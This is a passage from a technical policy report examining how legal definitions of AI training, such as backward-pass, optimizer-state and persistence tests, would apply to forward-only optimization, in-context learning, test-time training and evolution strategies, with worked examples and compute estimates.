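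### Why practice can beat the bound

MeZO fine-tunes models with billions of weights in tens of thousands of steps, fewer than the worst-case bounds suggest. The usual explanation is that the problem is easier than the number of weights implies.

Salimans and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a number from a list of features. If an engineer feeds it every feature twice, it has twice as many weights, but only the sum of each pair affects the output. Once the engineer rescales the nudges and the learning rate, the method behaves exactly as before. The same would be true with a thousand copies of each feature, because a random nudge would still affect the output only through the sums.

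Malladi and colleagues make this precise with the effective rank of the loss, which is the sum of its curvatures in all directions divided by the largest curvature. If the loss curves equally in 100 directions and is flat in all the others, the effective rank is 100, even for a billion weights. Noise along a flat direction barely changes the loss. They prove that the slowdown depends on the effective rank r instead of d. With one random direction per step, and some further assumptions about the shape of the loss, a forward-only method needs roughly r + 1 times as many steps as ordinary gradient descent.

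They could not check the effective rank of a large model directly because measuring it takes too much computation. They rely instead on earlier findings that the loss of a trained network curves sharply in only a few directions, and that developers can fine-tune language models by adjusting fewer than 200 numbers. Gasnikov and colleagues call the low-dimension explanation a hypothesis, not a consequence of the Nesterov–Spokoiny bound.

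Malladi and colleagues also assume in their proof that the model has already trained for many steps on the objective in question. For fine-tuning, they justify this by arguing that a suitable prompt makes the new task resemble the text prediction the model learned first. A network with random weights has had no such training, so their theorem doesn't establish whether forward-only training can work from scratch.

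### What this means for a backward-pass test

A backward-pass test tracks a saving in computation, since the weight 2.09 is equally useful, or equally dangerous, however the computer found the gradient of −9. Training from scratch without a backward pass could take a prohibitive amount of computation. A step with a backward pass takes about as much computation as three forward passes. A two-point estimate takes two, but if a model with a billion weights needs a billion times as many steps, the whole run takes about 670 million times as much computation. A developer would therefore use backward passes, and the test would catch the run.

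Fine-tuning could take much less computation to disguise. With an effective rank of 100, the same arithmetic gives about 67 times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning. If ordinary fine-tuning takes 1% of the computation of the original run, as Heim and Koessler found was typical, the forward-only version would take about two thirds as much as the original run. That is expensive but possible for the company that trained the model, and many others could do a smaller job. These figures ignore constants and depend on an effective rank that nobody has measured for large models.

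The legal definition also determines whether the extra computation counts. If training means running backward passes, a forward-only developer could use 67 times as much computation and declare none of it. The European Commission's narrower measure would count all of it, so the developer would reach a threshold sooner than a competitor using backpropagation.

The protection could also weaken as methods improve. Wang and colleagues propose an estimator that uses the low-dimensional structure of gradients to reduce both noise and bias, and report that it performs better as networks get wider. If such methods become usable on large models, a backward-pass test would cover less training from scratch too, even if its wording stayed the same.

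## The mathematics of learning from a prompt, and whether a change must last

A language model often answers more accurately when its prompt contains worked examples, even though its weights don't change. In 2022, three groups of researchers argued that the computation behind this in-context learning is a kind of training inside the forward pass. If that is literally true, a law that defines training with words such as "optimizes" or "learns" could cover ordinary use of a chatbot.

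### A gradient step inside an attention layer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass text, as a sequence of tokens, through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which lets a token draw on information from earlier tokens. A small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each token separately.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that a simplified attention layer can make the same prediction as a model that has just taken a training step. Suppose a prompt gives two examples, input 1 with answer 2 and input 2 with answer 4, and then asks for the answer to 3. A model with one weight, output = w × x, could learn from these examples by gradient descent. If w starts at 0, the model predicts 0 for both examples, so its errors are −2 and −4. If the loss is half the squared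 error, summed over the examples, the gradient is (−2 × 1) + (−4 × 2) = −10. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step raises w to 1, and the model then predicts 3 for input 3, half the correct answer of 6.

An attention layer gives each earlier token a key and a value, and gives the current token a query. It compares the query with each key to decide how much of each value to use. In this case the keys are the inputs 1 and 2, the values are the answers 2 and 4, and the query is 3. The layer multiplies the query by each key and then by the matching value, adds the results, and scales the total by 0.1:

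0.1 × (3 × 1 × 2 + 3 × 2 × 4) = 0.1 × (6 + 24) = 3

The prediction is the same, but there is no w in this calculation, and the layer's own weights do not change. The learning rate of 0.1 is built into those weights. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the loss over the examples instead of summing it, so their version needs a rate of 0.2 to reach 3.)

A second layer can take a second step. The first layer also subtracts the part of each example's answer that the first step explained, reducing the answers from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2. The second layer computes 0.1 × (3 × 1 × 1 + 3 × 2 × 2) = 1.5 and adds it to the first prediction, for a total of 4.5. Ordinary gradient descent would also predict 4.5, but it would do so by moving w from 1 to 1.5, while the layers change the data instead.

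The simplified layer uses the match scores directly, whereas standard attention first applies softmax, which turns them into positive shares that add up to one. For the query 3, the scores are 3 and 6, the shares are about 5% and 95%, and the layer returns about 3.9 before scaling. For the query 6, it returns about 4.0. A gradient step from w = 0 would give a prediction that doubles when the input doubles, so this softmax layer is not computing that step.

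### From small models to language models

Von Oswald and colleagues then tested whether training produces these hand-built weights. They trained small models with only linear attention layers (no softmax) on regression problems of ten examples each, generating a new random problem every time. After a simple rescaling, the weights of a trained one-layer model matched the construction, and the two performed equally well on inputs larger or smaller than those in training. Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer, and a modified form of gradient descent described them more accurately. Models with softmax also matched the construction, though less closely.

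*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a later theorem by Ahn and colleagues that strengthens the result for such puzzles. Under this theorem, a transformer with the best possible weights for the puzzles carries out one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which rescales the gradient before using it.

Gradient descent is only one of the methods that a transformer can imitate. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute a gradient step on one example or carry out one update of ridge regression, which calculates the best weights by formula. When they trained a 16-layer model on regression problems without noise, its predictions were closest to ordinary least squares, another direct formula, and much further from a single gradient step. Models with different numbers of layers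 resembled other methods. In the example above, least squares gives w = (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) / (1² + 2²) = 2 and the right answer, 6.

Researchers trained and tested all of these models on the same kind of puzzle. Language models, by contrast, learn to predict ordinary text, and nobody chooses their weights to imitate gradient descent. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) made the bolder claim that in-context learning in language models is "implicit finetuning". They showed that, with softmax removed from the attention formula, attending to the examples has the same effect as adding an update to a weight matrix.

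They also compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on six classification tasks, using language models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models for one pass on the same examples that they had put in the prompt, and changed only the weights that produce keys and values. In-context learning correctly answered more than 85% of the cases that fine-tuning had corrected. The two methods also moved the attention layers' outputs in related directions, with an average similarity of about 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger one, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and random changes score about 0.

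Those figures show only a loose resemblance. On one sentiment task, the smaller model scored 70.5% with no examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with the examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning and prompting are hardly the same procedure if their results differ this much, although a less restricted form of fine-tuning might have come closer to the prompted score.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, dispute the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent. They distinguish between whether some transformer weights can simulate gradient descent, which the proofs support, and whether the weights of real language models do so. In the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero in a model the size of LLaMA-7B, but the real matrices have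 far fewer entries near zero. The construction also has to scale its output by the number of examples, without an explanation of how a model would find that number.

The effect of example order is another argument that learning from a prompt differs from gradient descent. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order, because it adds up the gradients before updating the weights. Shen and colleagues prompted LLaMA-7B with eight examples in ten different orders. Its output probabilities varied more with the order than when they fine-tuned it on the examples, even with methods that process examples one at a time. In a broader comparison on four datasets, prompting and fine-tuning again changed the model's outputs differently. On a news classification task, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and took 512 to reach 69%.

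Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis". They could not test every subset of weights that might act as a small model inside the large one, so their results don't rule out a more limited version of it.

### Every prompt as a change in weights

In a different line of work, *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) finds an exact equivalence between adding a prompt and changing the weights, and it holds for standard attention with softmax. A prompt changes what the attention layer passes to the MLP. Suppose the layer passes on 2 without the prompt and 3 with it, and the first weight in the MLP is 4. With the prompt, the product is 3 × 4 = 12. Removing the prompt and raising the weight to 6 gives the same product, 2 × 6 = 12.

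The required change in the weight depends on the token. For another token, the attention layer might pass on 5 without the prompt and 6 with it. Multiplying 6 by the original weight of 4 gives 24, and getting 24 without the prompt requires a weight of 4.8. No single new weight replaces the prompt for both tokens. In a full-size model, the change for each token is a rank-1 matrix, which is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers.

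*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to whole models with the designs of Gemma, Llama, Falcon and Mistral, and to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. The team asked versions of Gemma 3 for a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. A patched copy run without the prompt gave almost the same probabilities and the same words, although the simplest form of the calculation was unstable at low numerical precision. Making the patches required running the original model on the full prompt and calculating new patches for every token, so a developer still needs the prompt.

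This equivalence is weak evidence of learning, because it holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network. Dherin and colleagues add evidence from a transformer trained on regression puzzles, where the implied weight changes lowered the loss in a similar way to fine-tuning and pointed in similar directions. They also show that the changes can be written as gradient descent, but they caution that this follows from algebra, since any series of additions to a weight is gradient descent on some loss.

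The rounding example from earlier shows how little that form means. An engineer who rounds 2.09 to 2.1 has taken a gradient step with a learning rate of 1 on the loss −0.01 × w, whose gradient is −0.01 everywhere. The loss is pointless, but a definition that required only "gradient descent on a loss" would still cover the rounding.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) extend the comparison to reinforcement learning in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*. They study prompts that contain a model's earlier attempts and their scores, and prove that attention can weight the attempts by score, much as a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm does. The match is exact only under their simplifying conditions.

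| Claim | Proved for | Tested on | Still an analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attention layer can take one gradient step (von Oswald and colleagues) | linear attention with chosen weights | small models trained on regression | that language models work this way |
| A transformer can run several learning methods (Akyürek and colleagues) | transformers with chosen weights | small models trained on regression | that language models use these methods |
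| Attending to examples updates the weights (Dai and colleagues) | attention without softmax | two language models, six tasks | "implicit finetuning" in models with softmax |
| A prompt equals a weight change for each token (Dherin and colleagues; Goldwaser and colleagues) | standard and modern transformer blocks | a regression model, Gemma 3 and Falcon | that the change amounts to training |

### What a definition has to protect

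The US Commerce Department's phrase "learns from data" also describes in-context learning, which behaves on the surface like a standard learning algorithm, as *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) points out. A prompt with a thousand worked examples would fit that description at least as well as a small fine-tuning run.

The word "optimizes" is no better by itself, because whether a prompt counted would depend on the method a model uses internally. Researchers have not settled which method even LLaMA-7B uses, though they can examine its weights. A company could not be expected to know whether its chatbot answers a question by gradient descent, by least squares or in some way that nobody has described.

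The definition therefore has to name what the process changes. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does so by referring to an AI's parameters, which prompting does not change. A drafter could go further and require that a computer write new values for stored weights. That would exclude the weight change in Dherin and colleagues' proof, which they stress belongs to a computation "that is never performed on the hardware". It would also exclude the imaginary w in the attention example, however long the prompt.

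Linear attention, which omits softmax, complicates this solution. A program using it can add up the examples as it reads them, 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1, and then delete them. It answers the question about 3 by multiplying 3 by the stored 1, and it can answer a question about 5 the same way. The stored 1 summarizes the prompt and is also exactly the weight that one gradient step produces. Anyone writing a rule that protects stored weights has to decide whether such a summary counts as a weight. With softmax, this shortcut is no longer exact, but Dherin and colleagues found that a fixed "thought patch" can approximate a prompt in a one-layer model, and that the approximation improves as they fit the patch to more sample questions.

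### Models that take gradient steps while reading

In test-time training, the model takes actual gradient steps. It reads a token, predicts the next one, compares its prediction with the token that follows, and updates some of its weights before continuing. This requires no separate labels because the text already contains the correct next token.

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a transformer of this kind with 3 billion parameters. Its attention reaches back only about 8,000 tokens, so it has to store anything earlier in its weights. It takes one gradient step per 1,000 tokens, or 128 steps for a text of 128,000 tokens, and keeps taking steps on the text it writes. The steps change only the MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks. Those blocks also have a second MLP, which stays fixed to protect what the model learned earlier.

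The model gained as much from longer texts as a transformer that attends to the whole text, and at 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times as fast. The steps it takes would meet a backward-pass test for training, even though the user has only asked a question about a long document.

The computation is tiny compared with treaty thresholds. The European Commission's formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for one such document, which is an overestimate because the gradients pass through only a quarter of the blocks. A service would reach 10²² FLOP only if it processed more than four million documents of this length and inspectors treated them all as one run. A popular service could process that many, so a rule that adds up small runs to stop developers from splitting a large one would also need a provision for test-time training.

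The model's ability to learn in this way comes from its original training. Tandon and colleagues simulated the test-time steps on every training text, measured the loss after those steps, and adjusted the starting weights to reduce it. That is training under any definition. A regulator can therefore impose conditions on the ability when the developer creates it, but those conditions do not control what the model later reads.

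Older test-time training layers are harder to classify. Each has its own small loss and learns to retrieve a token's value from its key. Tandon and colleagues note that such a layer becomes linear attention if the program always calculates the gradient at the starting weights instead of the latest ones. The same arithmetic can then count as training or inference, depending on how an engineer describes it. A backward-pass test might not identify this as training, because the gradient for a single linear layer with a squared-error loss is the error times the input, which a program can calculate without a backward pass through a network.

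Some systems also keep optimizer state during use. *Titans* (2025) describes a memory module that changes its weights more when the text is more surprising, with a rule equivalent to gradient descent with momentum. Momentum is a running average of past gradients, which is a form of optimizer state, so an optimizer-state test would count reading a long document as training. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that the original paper came without code and left several design choices open, which made its results difficult to reproduce. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) has since reported models with up to 1.3 billion parameters that use momentum in this way. One of them found a hidden passkey more than 90% of the time in texts eight times as long as those in its training.

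### Resetting and saving

A persistence test would exempt most of this activity, since these systems normally start each new text from the same weights. *ATLAS* (2025), which describes another memory module, makes a similar distinction. It uses the term "test time memorization" instead of "test time training" because typically no skill carries over once the program clears the memory.

In the toy model with a starting weight of 2 and a target weight of 3, suppose the program takes one gradient step each working day, and the first step moves the weight from 2 to 2.09. If the program resets the weight each evening, the weight is still 2 after a year. If the operator saves the weight each evening and starts from it the next morning, the weight reaches about 2.61 after ten days, the same as after ten steps of ordinary training. The chip does the same kind of work in both cases, and the only difference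 is whether the updated weight is kept overnight.

The test then depends on what "kept" means. If it means written to a disk, an operator can hold the new weights in a server's working memory for months without meeting the test. If it means available to a later session, the result depends on how long a session lasts. An assistant that works continuously for a year may have only one session, and a developer could do a 10²⁴ FLOP run in a session it never closes. The definition would also have to cover an operator who copies the weights to other machines, where thousands of people could use them before the session ends.

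Drafters could handle these cases by limiting both the hours and the computation in a session, and by treating any transfer to another machine or user as keeping the change. They would still have to deal with changes that are dangerous during the session, since a model could cause a catastrophe before it is reset. Limiting computation reduces this risk, but deleting the change afterward does not.

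Under a literal persistence test, a developer could also run a long job with no plan to save the result, look at the final scores, and then keep the weights. The job would become training only at that point, too late to require approval or security measures. A rule could avoid this by presuming that a developer will keep the weights unless the software resets them automatically. Inspectors would then have to check that software and establish that nobody had copied the weights, which is difficult for a file that fits on a portable drive.

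### Keeping the text instead of the weights

Even under a strict ban on saving weights, an operator could save the text that produced them. The model of Tandon and colleagues starts every document from known weights and updates them by a known rule, so rereading the same text will produce nearly the same updated weights. For a document of 128,000 tokens, this would take a few seconds on an H100 chip. An operator could therefore comply with the ban by deleting the weights every evening and still rebuild them the next morning.

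A developer who deleted the result of a two-year training run on 16 of these chips would need another two years to replay it, or would have to pay for many more chips. Developers can therefore easily evade the persistence test for small runs but not for large ones.

Newer systems reduce the computation needed for replaying even further because they need no gradient steps. They produce a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights that a program combines with the model's own. In *SHINE* (2026), a specially trained network takes a passage as input and generates the adapter in one forward pass. The model can then answer questions about the passage without having it in the prompt. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes a similar system, trained to make the model answer as it would with the document in the prompt. In *Internalizer* (2026), the base model's weights never change, and *Learning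 to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes a system that generates a new adapter for every query.

Developers need backward passes to train the network that writes the adapters, so every definition covers that stage. Once trained, the network produces each adapter as a set of new weights, without a backward pass, optimizer state or any change to the original model. A definition that covers only changes to the model's existing weights would miss these adapters, so a drafter who wants to protect stored weights should state that the definition includes them.

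The persistence test is harder to apply here. *vSFT* (2026) explains that a developer can store and edit such adapters as ordinary language and turn them into weights only when needed. In the system it proposes, an agent repeatedly updates its weights in response to a supervisor's comments. The developer could delete these updates after every task and keep the comments in a text file.

If keeping that file counts as keeping the change, the rule also covers an office worker who saves a useful prompt, or a chatbot that stores notes about its user. If it doesn't count, an operator can move a lasting improvement from weights into text and convert it back whenever it wants. So far, researchers have used these adapters mainly for documents, code repositories, task instructions and skills, and such uses add much less than a large training run does.

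Persistence is more useful as an exemption than as the definition of training. A rule could cover any process that optimizes stored weights, including adapters, and exempt small updates that the software resets automatically. Systems that make such updates to process long documents could then operate without approval, but developers could not exempt a large training run by promising to delete the result.

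## Experiments: models trained without backward passes

How much a backward-pass test would miss depends on what developers can train without backward passes and how much extra computation that takes. Researchers have tried forward-only training in three settings: training a network from random weights, fine-tuning an existing model on labelled examples, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its attempts. Forward-only training usually takes far more computation than backpropagation when it starts from random weights, but it may take less in reinforcement learning.

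The estimates below count an ordinary training step as three units of computation, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass.

### Training from random weights

Ma, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute*, trained a language model of 355 million weights from scratch in two ways. One run used AdamW, a common variant of Adam, with backward passes. The other estimated the gradient from two forward passes per step, as MeZO does. AdamW brought the loss on held-out text below 3.0, which is like choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens. The forward-only run's loss barely fell after the first few thousand steps and stayed near 8.5, which is like choosing among about 4,900. Each forward-only step took two units of computation instead of three, but the run never came close to AdamW's loss, so the number of extra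 steps it would need is unknown.

Developers can reduce the noise by testing many more nudges per step. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) made this practical with EGGROLL, a form of evolution strategies. EGGROLL nudges each weight matrix by a column of random numbers multiplied by a row. A chip can then multiply a whole batch by the shared weights in one operation and add a small correction for each altered copy of the model.

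With 1,048,576 copies per step, Sarkar and colleagues trained a network of about 4.9 million weights to predict text one character at a time. Its loss on new text was 3.40 bits per byte, slightly better than the 3.58 of a transformer with the same number of layers and the same width trained by backpropagation. The forward-only run took about 180 times as many chip-hours. The comparison also favors EGGROLL because they trained the transformer with plain gradient descent rather than Adam or AdamW. With only two copies per step, as in MeZO, the result was much worse.

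Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding*, reran EGGROLL on a different text collection, using models of about 8.4 million weights and 150 chip-hours per run. EGGROLL's loss was 2.21 nats per byte (a nat is about 1.44 bits), worse than the 2.00 to 2.11 they got with simultaneous perturbation, the older method with random signs. Their own design reached 1.76 by training two smaller networks separately on different parts of the data, so the nudges to one network added no noise to the other's estimate. With 64 pairs of nudges, each update took 128 forward passes, about 43 times the computation of an ordinary step.

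Calculations by Chaubard and colleagues agree with the bounds described earlier. At a constant noise level, the extra computation needed to avoid backward passes grows in proportion to the number of weights. The whole study took an estimated 80,000 chip-hours, even though the models were tiny. However, the paper cites another group's training of GPT-2 Small using only forward passes. That model is a smaller relative of the one whose training stalled for Ma and colleagues, so their failure may be partly due to their method.

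Two other 2026 experiments are on a similar scale. *Backpropagation-Free Trunk Training via the Split Forward Gradients* (2026) describes a model with 16.1 million weights that learned from exact slopes along random directions. Each step took 3.2 times as long as with backpropagation. After the same number of steps, the model's perplexity (the number of equally likely tokens that its loss corresponds to) was 2.6 times as high. A 2026 paper also titled *Beyond Backpropagation* describes a small transformer that trained for 48 hours with a Monte Carlo method, without gradients, and then predicted the next character correctly 47% of the time.

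*PotentialEP* (2026) reports much better results for an image generator of 78 million weights trained by equilibrium propagation. In this method, the network settles into a steady state, the program nudges the output toward the target, and the network settles again. The difference between the two states determines the weight updates. On a standard measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, where lower is better, the model scored 3.64, against 3.54 for the same design trained by backpropagation. The method does not use random directions, so it avoids the noise that grows with the number of weights. However, settling usually takes many passes through the network, and the images were only 32 pixels wide.

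| Experiment | Model | Without backpropagation | With backpropagation | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and colleagues | text, 4.9 million weights | 3.40 bits per byte | 3.58 | about 180 times the chip-hours |
| Chaubard and colleagues | text, 8.4 million weights | 1.76 nats per byte | not part of the comparison | about 43 times per update |
| *Split Forward Gradients* | text, 16.1 million weights | 2.6 times the perplexity | 1 | 3.2 times as long per step |
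| *PotentialEP* | images, 78 million weights | 3.64 | 3.54 | same number of steps, each with repeated settling |
| Ma and colleagues | text, 355 million weights | loss stalls near 8.5 | below 3.0 | two thirds per step, but no comparable result |

All these runs are far too small to reach any legal threshold. If the 180-fold increase in computation also applied to larger models, a run that takes 6 × 10²² FLOP with backpropagation would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ without it. That would exceed both the EU's threshold and the limit in the general ban proposed by Scher and colleagues. A computation threshold that counts forward passes would therefore cover the run, even though a backward-pass test would not.

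In the EGGROLL work, Sarkar and colleagues kept every weight and intermediate value in their network as an integer throughout training. A legal threshold that counts only floating-point operations would, read literally, miss almost all of this computation. California's SB 53 avoids the problem by counting integer operations as well.

### Fine-tuning on labelled examples

Forward-only training works much better when the model has already learned from a lot of text. According to *OAT-Rephrase* (2025), MeZO came within 1% of full fine-tuning with backward passes on 7 of 11 language tasks and needed a twelfth of the memory. Malladi and colleagues report that it took as little as half the chip-hours.

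A run can use fewer chip-hours without performing fewer operations, because a model that fits on one chip for forward passes may need several for backpropagation, and those chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At the same batch size, MeZO saves computation only if it needs fewer than 1.5 times as many steps as backpropagation. With ten times as many steps, it would take about 6.7 times as much computation.

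*Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) reduces the number of steps by using large batches and many nudges in each one. The team fine-tuned OPT-13B, an open model with 13 billion weights, in 70 steps. On a sentiment task, the resulting model was 3.1% more accurate than models trained with MeZO or backpropagation. An exact gradient contains more information than an estimate, so this lead may reflect how well the team tuned each method. The method also saves memory. The paper puts the memory for training a 30-billion-weight model with Adam at about 600 gigabytes, against about 60 for forward passes alone.

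Ma and colleagues offer a reason why fine-tuning is easier. They measured how closely the direction of a two-pass estimate matches that of the true gradient, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. For random nudges, the expected size of this score is about √(2/(πd)), where d is the number of trained weights. With 350 million weights, it is about 0.00004. When they fine-tuned only a small adapter of 790,000 weights, it was about 0.0009, roughly 20 times higher.

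A computation threshold often covers neither ordinary nor forward-only fine-tuning on labelled examples. A 13-billion-weight model using only forward passes would have to process about 380 billion tokens to reach 10²² FLOP, and the 11 tasks in the MeZO comparison involve far less text. A backward-pass test with no minimum size would cover ordinary fine-tuning, which uses backward passes, and exempt the forward-only version, although the resulting models perform about equally well.

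Many of these methods share code, so their results are not fully independent. *Inference-Native Zeroth-Order Optimization for LLMs* (2026) counts 22 methods with public code that came after MeZO and finds that 18 of them descend from it, including 16 that keep or modify its training code. An error or a lucky choice in that code could affect many of the results.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the score often has no slope. If a model has to make 36 from the numbers 3, 5 and 7, (5 + 7) × 3 is right and a near miss is wrong. Methods based on backpropagation work around this by calculating how to make the successful answers more likely. Evolution strategies need only the scores, so developers can use them without this workaround.

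In 2017 experiments by Salimans and colleagues with games and simulated robots, evolution strategies needed more attempts than methods with backward passes. The researchers estimated that each attempt took two-thirds less computation, so evolution strategies can use up to three times as many attempts before they take more computation overall. Sarkar and colleagues compared EGGROLL with the 2017 method on 16 games and control tasks, using small networks. EGGROLL did better on seven, about as well on seven and worse on two.

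Evolution strategies have a larger compute advantage per answer when training language models. A standard method such as GRPO, which compares a group of answers to the same question, generates the answers with forward passes, then runs a forward and a backward pass over them to update the weights. If GRPO trains on each answer once, it uses about four units of compute per answer, compared with one for evolution strategies.

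*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) tested seven models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights on Countdown, a number puzzle like the example above. The team changed every weight, used only 30 altered copies per step for 500 steps, and gave each method the same number of attempts. The average gain over the original model was 36.4% for evolution strategies, 21.4% for GRPO with groups of 30 answers, and 17.9% for PPO, an older method that uses backward passes. On the smallest model, evolution strategies reached 14.4% accuracy, while the other two methods reached 0.3%.

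Success with 30 copies is surprising if the number of trained weights determines the noise, as Ma and colleagues argue. The paper suggests this works because a trained language model may have relatively few directions that matter, which is also the usual explanation for MeZO.

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports an independent rerun with the same code on two models of 1 and 1.5 billion weights. Evolution strategies came within 3 to 4 percentage points of GRPO instead of clearly beating it, and the paper concludes that they can make a model lose earlier abilities. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes the loss mainly to overfitting on a small training set and finds that other abilities largely survive under suitable settings. Whichever paper is right about forgetting, a backward-pass test has a serious gap because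 it would miss a method that comes within a few points of GRPO.

Sarkar and colleagues report similar results on larger models and harder problems:

- On Countdown, a model with 1.5 billion weights reached 35% accuracy with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO, given the same hardware and time.
- On five sets of mathematics problems, a 4-billion-weight model improved from an average of 28.0% to 41.4% with either method. The team took the reinforcement-learning scores from another paper with matching settings.
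- A 14-billion-weight model trained for 12 hours on 32 chips. Its accuracy rose from 13% to 30% on one competition, from 7% to 33% on another, and from 11% to 13% on a third. They could not run GRPO for comparison because Adam's stored averages took up too much memory.

They chose the best version of the 14-billion-weight model based on its score in the first of those competitions, which probably inflates that score. A second group, Kaya and Hashemi, has since run EGGROLL in fourteen settings with models of up to 14 billion weights (*EGGROLL, Unrolled*, 2026). They compared it with their own variant and not with backpropagation, so their work confirms that EGGROLL runs at this scale but not that it performs as well as GRPO.

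Most of these runs would fall below a threshold of 10²² FLOP. If each of the 30 copies in the Countdown experiment answers 200 questions per step, with 1,000 tokens per answer, the largest model uses about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/200 of the threshold. Sarkar and colleagues also ran a 7-billion-weight model on 128 chips for either 12 or 24 hours (their paper gives both figures). If the chips were H100s running at full speed, the total would be between 6 × 10²¹ and 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, close to the level at which Scher and colleagues would require approval.

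The saving in computation also affects where a regulator should set a limit. By the four-to-one estimate, a reinforcement-learning job that takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP with GRPO might take 5 × 10²² with evolution strategies. The draft's ceiling of 10²³ for further training of finished models would prohibit the GRPO job but allow the evolution-strategies job, if inspectors approved the technique. To treat both jobs the same way, a regulator would have to base the ceiling on the method that takes less computation.

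### How far a backward-pass test reaches

For now, a backward-pass test would cover nearly all serious training of language models from random weights, because attempts to do this with only forward passes have either failed or produced tiny models using far more computation. The test would not reliably cover fine-tuning, and its most serious gap is in reinforcement learning, where developers have an ordinary commercial reason to drop backward passes. None of the experiments used models close in size to the largest commercial ones, and the researchers mostly chose the tasks themselves, so the test might work better or worse at that scale.

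A drafter could try to repair the test by adding "or equivalent" after "backward pass". Several methods show how much that phrase leaves open.

Geoffrey Hinton's Forward-Forward algorithm (2022) replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass, as *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) explains. Each layer has its own objective, called goodness, which should be high for real data and low for false data. If a layer multiplies an input of 3 by a weight of 2, its output is 6. If goodness is the square of the output, then goodness is 36 and its derivative with respect to the weight is 2 × 6 × 3 = 36. The program raises the weight for real data and lowers it for false data. It calculates a derivative, but no information returns from later layers. *The Price of Locality* (2026) assumes that the algorithm underperforms backpropagation and examines why.

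*NoProp* (2025) trains a network without a full backward or forward pass. Its reported results on small images of digits and objects are better than those of earlier methods without backpropagation. The full title excludes only "full" back-propagation, so part of the network may still compute gradients internally, and a lawyer could argue that this meets the test.

Direct feedback alignment sends an error backward, but uses fixed random numbers in place of the later weights. In the two-weight model, the first weight's gradient of −18 was the error multiplied by the second weight, 2, and the input. If the random number replacing the 2 is 0.5, the result is −4.5, which has the right sign but is not the gradient. *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (2026) extends this approach to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It narrows the gap to backpropagation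 on smaller image sets but does not close it.

| Method | Carries an error backward | Finds the true gradient | Uses a loss or score to set weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | yes | yes | yes |
| Nudging one weight at a time | no | very nearly | yes |
| Evolution strategies | no | only on average | yes |
| Forward-Forward | only within a layer | no, each layer has its own objective | yes |
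| Direct feedback alignment | yes, by a shortcut | no | yes |
| Rounding the weights | no | no | no |

If "equivalent" means a procedure that finds the same gradient, it covers nudging one weight at a time, which is impractical for a large model, but arguably excludes evolution strategies, which developers use. If it means a procedure that works backward, it covers feedback alignment but still excludes evolution strategies. If it means anything that serves the same purpose, it covers every method in the table except rounding, but then the words "backward pass" no longer limit the definition. A developer choosing a new method would have to guess which meaning a court would adopt.

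A clearer rule could define training as any procedure that uses a loss, error or reward to compute new values for stored weights, and name the backward pass as one example. This definition would cover every forward-only method in these experiments but exclude ordinary rounding and evaluation. A computation threshold could exempt the small runs. The definition is close to the one by Scher and colleagues but more explicit about what "optimizes" means.

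The rule would also have to specify whose computation counts. In Ma and colleagues' own proposal, one machine runs the backward pass while idle chips run 1,024 extra forward passes per step to estimate how far each weight can safely move. For a 770-million-weight model, this reached AdamW's final loss in 3.9 hours instead of 7.5. A test limited to backward passes would count the main machine's work but not the forward passes that nearly halved the training time. Counting all computation that contributes to the new weights, as the European Commission does, would include both.

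## Experiments: how much optimizer state training needs

Sarkar and colleagues could not run GRPO on their 14-billion-weight model because Adam's running averages took up too much memory. An optimizer-state test would treat these averages as the legal sign of training. The test works only while developers need the averages, and researchers have spent years trying to shrink or remove them, mainly to save memory.

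### Why large runs keep the averages

Training computes each gradient from a small batch of examples, so the gradient varies a lot from one batch to the next. Adam's first average smooths out this variation, and its second average makes the steps smaller for weights whose gradients have recently been large.

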